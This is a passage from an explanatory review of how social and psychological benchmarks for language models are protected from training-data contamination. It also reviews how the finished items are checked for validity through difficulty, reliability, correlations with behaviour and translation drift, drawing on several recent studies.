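| New content | Recall of old wording and answers | Familiar structure; leaks after publication | Writing the items and collecting new human answers |
| Private item pool | Copies of the items in training text | Familiar structure; leaked source material | Outsiders can't inspect the items |
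| Marker string in files | Accidental training on marked files | Copies and discussions without the marker | Almost none |
| Dated releases | Exposure before the release date | Familiar structure; exposure of every later model | Continual writing and checking |
| Regenerated items | Recall of particular wording | Familiar structure; faults in the generator | Checking every new batch |

Angulo and colleagues argue that keeping a pool of test items private prevents only one of five ways answers can reach a model, which is through the items themselves appearing in the training text. The model may also have read the writer's source material, learned of a later event that settles the question, practised on many items of the same pattern, or found the answer during the test.

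Source material is a concern for social items, even when the finished items are kept secret. For example, a model may have read the social media posts that inspired some of ToMBench's stories, including people's own explanations of a hint. Events that settle a question are less of a concern than in forecasting tests, because the answer to a false-belief item depends only on the story.

Keeping test items private does not stop developers from training a model on similar ones. ARC-AGI is a set of grid puzzles with private test items. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that it had trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public puzzles from the first edition, and that the model then solved 94% of the private ones. This is a flaw if the test is meant to measure how well a model copes with unfamiliar types of puzzle, rather than its skill at this type.

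Keeping test items private has other drawbacks. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that private testing usually relies on a trusted third party, which creates bottlenecks. Private items also miss the public scrutiny that exposed the faulty answer keys in ToMi and the broken questions in IntentBench. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing a random sample of the items, or by letting outside experts answer the private ones under an agreement not to share them. Testing a commercial model also means sending the items to the company's computers, so they stay private only if the company doesn't keep them for training.

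A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a developer puts in every file of a test. Companies can then exclude any document containing the string from their training data. Adding one takes almost no effort, but it works only if companies filter for it and people copy it along with the items. A story reprinted in a journal article in 1994 has no marker, and somebody who pastes one question into a forum will probably leave the marker out. *Excess Separability* notes that four of the best-known general benchmarks do not have one.

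Companies do not always use existing markers to filter their training data. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, an online essay, both Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 could reproduce the string from BIG-bench, the large benchmark that introduced the practice. The string also appears in blog posts, so this shows only that some marked text was in their training data. *Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (2024) reports more direct evidence about an early version of GPT-4, which recalled large portions of the code for several BIG-bench tasks, including one on social bias.

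Google looks for the text of known test questions instead of markers. The essay argues that this misses tests Google hasn't thought of and conversations about a question. A commenter with knowledge of Gemini's training replied that the method should catch such conversations, because it searches for the question itself. It may catch those that quote the question, but a paraphrase would be harder to find.

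Dated releases and regenerated items are meant to test models on material they have not trained on. Later models may still train on the new items, on papers that quote them and on datasets built from them. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (2026) describes rebuilding tests as costly and notes that the new versions can leak again. For social items, checking probably takes the most work, as it did for CogToM, and each new set also needs its own human results.

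A model that can search the web may also find the answers during the test. For example, it could look up the scoring instructions for the child version of the faux pas test, even if the developer had removed them from its training data. Most social tests can be run without web access, because a model needs no tools to answer a question about a short story. If a test requires tools, Angulo and colleagues recommend isolating the system and reading the record of what it did. They also want developers to report this for every test run, since a benchmark's author can't know how someone else will run it.

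### Evidence that the defences work

The clearest results from 2026 show that filters miss most reworded copies of test items. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filtering methods to the reworded duplicates they had found for the two programming tests. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Together, the methods removed about 11% for one test and less than 1% for the other. These filters are designed to catch near-identical text, so they may still work well for exact copies. Even so, Olmo 3's training data contained word-for-word copies of about half of a logic test that its developers used to report its performance. They have since corrected the error.

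Even developers with full access to the training data cannot be sure whether a model has memorised test items. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic calls decontamination "not an exact science" and warns that memorisation may have inflated the model's near-perfect score on a 2025 mathematics competition.

There is even less evidence for social and psychological tests. GenPT replaces the classic projective pictures with 28 new scenes and 13 new inkblots, which psychologists and art experts reviewed. The new pictures can't have been in the training data of models that already existed, so they prevent recall of the old cards. But Wang and colleagues do not compare the same models on old and new pictures, so the size of the benefit is unknown. They have also posted the new pictures online and asked that nobody train models on them.

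Developers rarely report enough for others to judge. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine 41 documents, including companies' model reports and evaluation papers, for statements about the five routes. None covered all five. The two readers often disagreed about how to classify statements, so the study's detailed percentages are less dependable than this overall result.

A developer of a new social benchmark could, with moderate effort, collect the missing evidence on whether models memorise items or learn their pattern. The developer would keep a random half of the items private and write a smaller private set that tests the same ability with a different structure. For false beliefs, the original items might use the usual story of a moved object, and the smaller set might describe a man who prepares for a meeting without knowing that his colleagues have cancelled it. If later models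 improve only on the published half, they have probably memorised items. If they improve on both halves but not on the smaller set, they have probably learned the pattern of the original items. The developer would also need human results for all three sets to check whether the items in the smaller set are simply harder.

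## Studies of whether the finished items measure the construct

Expert reviewers can judge whether an item looks relevant, but they have to guess how people will answer it. Once people or models have taken the finished test, the developer can check their answers for signs that the items have drifted from the construct they were meant to measure.

| Evidence | How to obtain it | Possible sign of drift |
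|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Count how many respondents answer the item correctly | An adapted item is much easier or harder than its original |
| Discrimination | Compare high and low scorers on the item | High scorers do no better than low scorers |
| Reliability | Repeat or reword the test, or compare its items with each other | Answers change with the wording or the order of the options |
| Agreement with related tests | Correlate scores with another test of the construct | The new version agrees less than the old one did |
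| Separation from unrelated tests | Correlate scores with, say, a vocabulary test | The social test ranks people much as the vocabulary test does |
| Prediction of behaviour | Observe respondents in realistic situations | High scorers behave no differently from low scorers |

### Difficulty and discrimination

An item's difficulty is the share of respondents who get it right, so a higher figure means an easier item. Its discrimination is how well it separates respondents who do well on the whole test from those who do badly.

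Suppose a developer tries two versions of the item about Marta's hidden disappointment. Each version is given to a different group of 100 people, along with the same 19 other items. In one version the orchestra place goes to a rival whom Marta dislikes, and in the other it goes to her flatmate Jonas. The developer then compares the 30 highest scorers in each group with the 30 lowest.

| Version | Correct in top 30 | Correct in bottom 30 | Difficulty | Discrimination |
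|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 27 | 12 | 39/60 = 65% | (27 − 12)/30 = 0.50 |
| Flatmate | 18 | 21 | 39/60 = 65% | (18 − 21)/30 = −0.10 |

The two versions are equally difficult, but in the flatmate version the best respondents choose the keyed answer slightly less often than the worst. The best respondents may have noticed that Marta could really be thrilled for Jonas. A value near or below zero is a good reason to reread the item and its key.

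Many researchers instead use the item-total correlation, which compares success on one item with the score on the others. Both methods judge an item against the rest of the test. If "reject the displayed emotion" gives the correct answer for all 20 stories, every item may discriminate well because some people have spotted the rule and others haven't.

### Reliability

Reliability is the consistency of scores. A developer can give the same test twice, compare two versions of it, or check whether people who get one item right tend to get the others right. The usual statistic for this last check is Cronbach's alpha. When the items vary about equally, it depends on the number of items, k, and their average correlation with each other, r:

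alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With 20 items and an average correlation of 0.10, alpha is 2/2.9 ≈ 0.69. With five items and the same average correlation, it is 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36, so short tests usually have a low alpha.

A high alpha doesn't show what the items measure. Twenty near-copies of one story would have a very high alpha but cover very little of the construct. If alpha rises sharply after a model expands a test, the new items may simply be more alike.

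### Emotional-intelligence items written by ChatGPT-4

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave people new test items written by ChatGPT-4. They started with five published multiple-choice tests. ChatGPT-4 first answered the original items, and the researchers gave it the correct answers to those it had missed. They then asked it for new items with answer keys, and revised their prompts until the output had the right format.

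As a check for copying, 434 people rated how similar the 105 new scenarios were to the originals on a scale from 1 to 7. For 92 of the new scenarios, no original received a rating of 5 or more. Another 467 people, in five groups, each took the original and new versions of one test, as well as a vocabulary test and a different test of emotional intelligence. In the table, an arrow points from the original version to the new one.

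| What respondents choose | People | Average score | Alpha | Correlation between versions | Correlation with the other emotional test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How someone should handle a problem | 90 | 69% → 93% | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.26 → 0.12 |
| What someone feels | 94 | 63% → 62% | 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.45 → 0.38 |
| Which two emotions someone feels | 91 | 68% → 47% | 0.57 → 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.20 → 0.14 |
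| What they would think when upset at work | 95 | 54% → 65% | 0.76 → 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.18 → 0.18 |
| What they would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | 97 | 54% → 49% | 0.49 → 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.33 |

Across all five tests, people averaged 62% on the original items and 63% on the new ones. Schlegel and colleagues report that the two sets were statistically equivalent in difficulty, ruling out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations. But the averages were close because large differences on individual tests cancelled out. The new version of one test was 24 percentage points easier than the original and the new version of another was 21 points harder, so a developer could not replace either original with its new version.

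No other property passed the equivalence test. Average ratings of clarity and realism differed by little more than one point out of 100. When people sorted the scenarios into piles by content, they made slightly fewer piles for the new ones (6.4 against 6.9), so ChatGPT-4's scenarios were probably a little less varied. The new items had a lower average correlation with the other emotional test than the old ones (0.24 against 0.32) and a lower correlation with vocabulary (0.14 against 0.24). The lower correlation with vocabulary would be an improvement if it meant that reading skill mattered less, but since both correlations were lower, the new scores could also contain more noise. The samples were too small to establish either difference.

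The test of two blended emotions shows the clearest signs of drift. Its new version was harder, people rated it less clear (74 against 86), and it correlated only 0.27 with the original. Unreliable tests can't correlate strongly, but researchers can roughly correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two alphas. This gives 0.27/√(0.57 × 0.43) ≈ 0.55 for blended emotions, compared with about 0.92 for the test about other people's emotions at work. The correction is crude, because it gives an impossible 1.98 for the test of single emotions, so an alpha of 0.11 must understate how reliable that version is. ChatGPT-4 also supplied the answer keys for the new blended-emotion items, so some of them may be wrong.

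People found the new items on handling problems clearer than the originals, but almost everyone answered almost all of them correctly, so the test can hardly distinguish one person from another. A panel that rated only clarity and relevance would have preferred the new version.

The new version of the test about upsetting moments at work had a higher alpha (0.94) than the original, possibly because its items made the answer pattern easier to spot. Each item has two helpful thoughts and two unhelpful ones, and the respondent picks two. People who noticed this pattern would do well throughout, which would raise alpha. Scores on the new version agreed no better with scores on the other emotional test, so the extra consistency didn't bring it closer to what that test measures.

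The format of this test also affects comparisons between people and models. Six models averaged 86% on the original items, against 56% in an earlier human sample. But respondents are asked what they would think, and an honest person may admit to brooding over an unfair boss while knowing that it doesn't help. Part of the gap may therefore arise because models give good advice while people report their habits.

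### Whether social scores separate from academic ones

If a test measures a specifically social ability, its scores should agree more with other social tests than with tests of mathematics or general knowledge. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to check this in *Academically intelligent LLMs are not necessarily socially intelligent*, using a benchmark called SESI. They collected popular posts from a Reddit forum for relationship advice. GPT-3.5 shortened each post to a situation and a question, then wrote the correct answer from the five most popular replies. The wrong options were either answers to other questions about the same situation, as in Social IQa, or plausible answers that took a different position from the correct one. Experts removed faulty items, and the final test has 100 items for each of five abilities.

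Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, all now long out of date, on SESI and nine academic benchmarks. SESI correlated less with the academic benchmarks than those benchmarks did with each other, and the researchers concluded that social intelligence is distinct from academic intelligence in models.

The scores support a weaker conclusion. SESI scores have a correlation of 0.53 with scores on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and about 0.7 with scores on RACE, a reading test for Chinese school students. Neither correlation is low. The oldest model, davinci, scored 0.4% on SESI. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so davinci probably failed to produce answers the scoring software could read. This model accounts for about two thirds of the variation in SESI scores, and without it the correlation with MMLU rises to about 0.65.

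How the items were written may also have lowered the correlations. GPT-3.5 had the highest SESI score, 55.2%, slightly ahead of GPT-4, even though GPT-4 beat it on every academic benchmark. GPT-3.5 also wrote the correct answers, so its score may partly reflect how well they matched its own style or judgement. An unreliable test also correlates less with everything, so it could look "distinct" without measuring anything distinct. Comparing SESI with a second social benchmark would have helped, because SESI should correlate more strongly with that benchmark than with MMLU.

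The wrong answers are better evidence that the test measures something social, because a model could make the most common kind of mistake and still be good at mathematics. Xu and colleagues examined 50 errors from each model and found that the most common cause was superficial friendliness. For example, models recommended tolerance towards someone who had caused harm, however serious the harm.

### Tests of prejudice and morality compared with behaviour

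Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2026), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, compared models' test scores with how the models behave. They gave 17 models three self-report inventories made for people: the Ambivalent Sexism Inventory, the Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale and the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. The sexism inventory covers both hostility towards women and "benevolent" sexism, which portrays women as pure but in need of men's protection. The morality questionnaire measures how much someone values care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers presented each item separately and ran every test five times.

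They checked reliability by changing the prompt in three ways and counting how often a model kept its answer.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 and two researchers reworded the items | Most models were about as consistent as people |
| The answer scale ran in the opposite direction | Most models were much less consistent; the lowest results were 19% and 28% |
| "Your answer:" became "Your answer?" | Most models kept at least 75% of their answers |

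For the rewording, the models were compared with 150 people in the United States who answered both versions in one session. Some of these people may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make the human standard stricter. Two small Gemma models fell below the human range on the racism scale in all five runs.

The results for reversed scales are the most worrying. A person who strongly disagrees with a statement will still do so if that option moves from the top of the list to the bottom. A model that keeps only 19% of its answers when the scale is reversed is about as consistent as if it chose at random, so its score mostly reflects the order of the options. Multiple-choice ability tests can have the same problem, which is why CogToM asked each question with the options in several orders.

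Jung and colleagues then tested whether three relations that earlier research had found in people also held in the models. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of 0.47), those that valued authority more tended to show more benevolent sexism (0.43), and those that valued fairness more tended to show less hostile sexism (−0.37). All three correlations are in the expected direction, which the researchers take as confirmation. But with only 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.77.

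For behaviour, the researchers chose one realistic task for each construct:

- **Sexism:** Each model wrote 48 reference letters, half for a woman named Kelly and half for a man named Joseph, with the same ages and occupations. A program counted words linked to gender stereotypes, such as those describing warmth or leadership.
- **Racism:** The models recommended neighbourhoods to people moving to large American cities. The requests differed only in whether the person was Black or white, and the researchers measured whether white users got recommendations for better-off areas.
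- **Morality:** The models gave advice on everyday dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured each moral value.

None of the inventories predicted the models' behaviour well. If they had, models with higher sexism scores would have written more stereotyped letters. For morality, the correlations were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, they were negative, ranging from weak to strong, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, scored low on sexism but filled its letters for women with words about warmth and kindness. Within a model family, larger models tended to score lower on racism but show more bias in their housing advice.

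Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers the caution that companies train into their models, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain the reversal if larger models are better at detecting sensitive questions. Larger models may also have learned more about which neighbourhoods are rich or mostly white, and a model can't steer people by race without that information.

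A low correlation can also come from a poor measure of behaviour. The word list for the letters includes "do", "know" and "think" as signs of an assertive description, and the program counted any word that began with an entry on the list, so "document" would count as assertive. The behavioural comparison also had only 16 models, after one was left out because it could not follow the instructions, and correlations between about −0.5 and 0.5 are hard to tell from zero in a group that small. The links can be weak even for people. The medical applicants' test scores barely predicted their accounts of past behaviour. Still, someone who used these inventories to choose the least prejudiced model could easily have picked one of the worst.

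These results concern self-descriptions, so they don't show that ability tests fail in the same way. But the developer of a hinting test could use the same design to check whether models that score well also respond to users' hints in ordinary conversations.

### Questionnaires set in realistic situations

A developer might rewrite a questionnaire's items to bring them closer to real use. Choi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Established Psychometric vs. Ecologically Valid Questionnaires*, compared two versions each of the Big Five Inventory and the Portrait Values Questionnaire with Value Portrait, a set of items that several of the same researchers had built from real requests for advice. In one Value Portrait item, someone asks what to do about a wedding if the groom's seriously ill father dies close to the date. The model reads a reply advising the couple to cancel the wedding for now,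 and rates how similar the reply is to its own thoughts.

Ten models took all the tests. Their scores on the 40-item values questionnaire differed from their scores on Value Portrait by an average of 0.74 points on a six-point scale. The two methods often ranked a model's values in a similar order, but their rankings of personality traits mostly had little in common.

Models' answers to items for the same value had an average correlation of 0.44 or 0.49 on the established values questionnaires, depending on the version, compared with 0.22 on Value Portrait. Choi and colleagues suspected that models were recognising what each item measured and giving the expected answer. When they asked the models to name the value each item measured, the models were right 89% to 95% of the time on the established questionnaires and 20% of the time on Value Portrait. But recognition can't be the whole explanation,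 because models always recognised the items on stimulation, or love of excitement, and their answers to those items were still negatively correlated.

Value Portrait's own labels may also partly explain the low figures. Value Portrait had 46 people rate the replies and fill in short established questionnaires. It linked a reply to a value or trait if the correlation between the ratings and the questionnaire scores was above 0.3 and statistically significant. With 520 replies and 15 values and traits, about 170 of the 7,800 correlations would pass that threshold by chance even if no reply measured anything. Models may fail to name the value behind an item because the item has little to do with that value.

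Another experiment points to the same weakness. Choi and colleagues told models to answer as heroes, such as Harry Potter, or as villains, such as Darth Vader. On the established questionnaires, the villains valued power more and the heroes were kinder. On Value Portrait, the heroes scored higher on everything, including power and neuroticism. They conclude that the models could not carry a persona over to realistic situations. But most people would expect a villain to reject sensible advice of every kind, so the scores may partly reflect how readily a character agrees with the replies in general.

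The results for ordinary personas favour Value Portrait more clearly. When models answered as a man or a woman, their personality scores differed by about 1.9 points on the established 44-item Big Five Inventory and by 0.23 on Value Portrait. The difference between men and women in a large survey of people was 0.05.

Value Portrait still relies on models' descriptions of themselves. Unlike the reference letters, it doesn't record what a model does when someone asks for help, so its realistic setting isn't enough to show that its scores predict behaviour.

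### Translation as a source of drift

An item can lose its meaning in translation, or keep it but become easier or harder. In *XToM*, Chan, Yim and colleagues (2025) studied theory of mind in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. They took 300 stories or dialogues each from the English datasets ToMi, FANToM (conversations) and NegotiationToM (negotiations). GPT-4o translated them, and three people per language corrected the translations.

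The team also dealt with two problems that a sentence-by-sentence check could miss. English names might influence a model differently in a Japanese story, so they replaced the names with "Person" and a number. GPT-4o could translate the same answer label in two ways, such as "Découvrir-Préférence" and "Découvrir la préférence" for "Discover-Preference". Native speakers chose one translation for each label, and the team used it throughout.

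Reviewers then scored the translations out of 100 under a standard scheme for counting errors. The German ToMi stories scored 94.1 before correction and 99.3 afterwards. An automatic measure of similarity between the texts fell from 0.913 to 0.911, so a developer who relied on it would have missed the improvement.

The models' performance on theory of mind varied by language, although they understood the languages well. In a published example, models answered a factual question about a ToMi story correctly in all five languages, but their answers to a question about a character's belief differed between languages. Chan and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning about minds doesn't carry over reliably from one language to another.

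The belief questions may also have changed in translation. Mandarin has several verbs for "think", including *yǐwéi*, which usually implies that the belief is wrong. A translator could reasonably use it in "Where does Sally think the ball is?", but it would give away much of the answer. Answers to the factual question would not reveal the problem, because that question doesn't contain the verb. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar effect in English, where "thinks" shifts models' answers. Translation can also add clues about relationships. In a French version of the faux pas about Elin's soup, Ravi has to address her as *tu* or *vous*, which tells the reader how close they are.

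A good translation also preserves errors in the original. A translation reviewer would give full marks to a perfect French version of one of ToMi's faulty stories. Reviewers also score errors relative to the number of words. FANToM's English dialogues average 636 words, so one wrong verb hardly changes the score, even if the answer depends on that verb.

Multi-ToM used a model to translate ToMBench and checked many samples by translating them back into English. This can catch lost content, but it can miss distinctions that English doesn't usually mark. The Chinese verb *yǐwéi*, which often implies that a belief is mistaken, would probably come back as "think", and the French *tu* and *vous* would both come back as "you".

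Developers can find problems that these checks miss by giving each version to native speakers and comparing people who have the same score on the rest of the test. Suppose that, among people who get 15 of the other 19 items right, 80% of French speakers but only 50% of Japanese speakers answer the remaining item correctly. Test theorists call this differential item functioning. The translators then know to review that item, though the difference doesn't show which version is flawed.

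### Whether a few models can serve as a sample

Most of these statistics assume a sample of individuals who differ from one another. Jung and colleagues left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis (which looks for groups of items that people tend to answer alike) because nobody has established what a sample of language models should consist of. They treat each model as one individual. Other researchers create a sample by giving one model many personas, but the results may then depend on which personas they chose.

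Choi and colleagues calculated correlations between items across their ten models, five of which came from OpenAI. Related models often share training data and methods, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a developer has 16 models, four from each of four companies, and models from the same company correlate 0.7 with each other. For estimating an average, the 16 models provide about as much information as 16/(1 + 3 × 0.7) ≈ 5 unrelated models.

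A wide range of ability causes a different problem. If the sample runs from tiny models to the strongest available, the strong ones will do better on nearly every item, whether it concerns hidden emotions or algebra. Those items will then seem to discriminate well, and alpha will be high, even if the test measures only general ability. Comparing models of similar overall strength would reduce this effect but leave fewer models to compare.

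Human item statistics are easier to collect, but they only partly apply to models. Schlegel and colleagues compared the difficulty of 105 original items for people and for six models. The correlation was 0.46, so human difficulty accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in difficulty for models (0.46² ≈ 0.21). Agreement among the models was much higher, at 0.88 on a related measure. This suggests that the same items are hard for all six, and that the models are far from being six independent test-takers.

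The ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory has two items on extraversion, one of which is about being reserved and is reverse-scored. In people, the two items usually correlate positively after reverse scoring. Among the models in Choi and colleagues' study, the correlation was −0.23, which could not have been predicted from human data. The sign may have changed because the models tended to agree with both statements.
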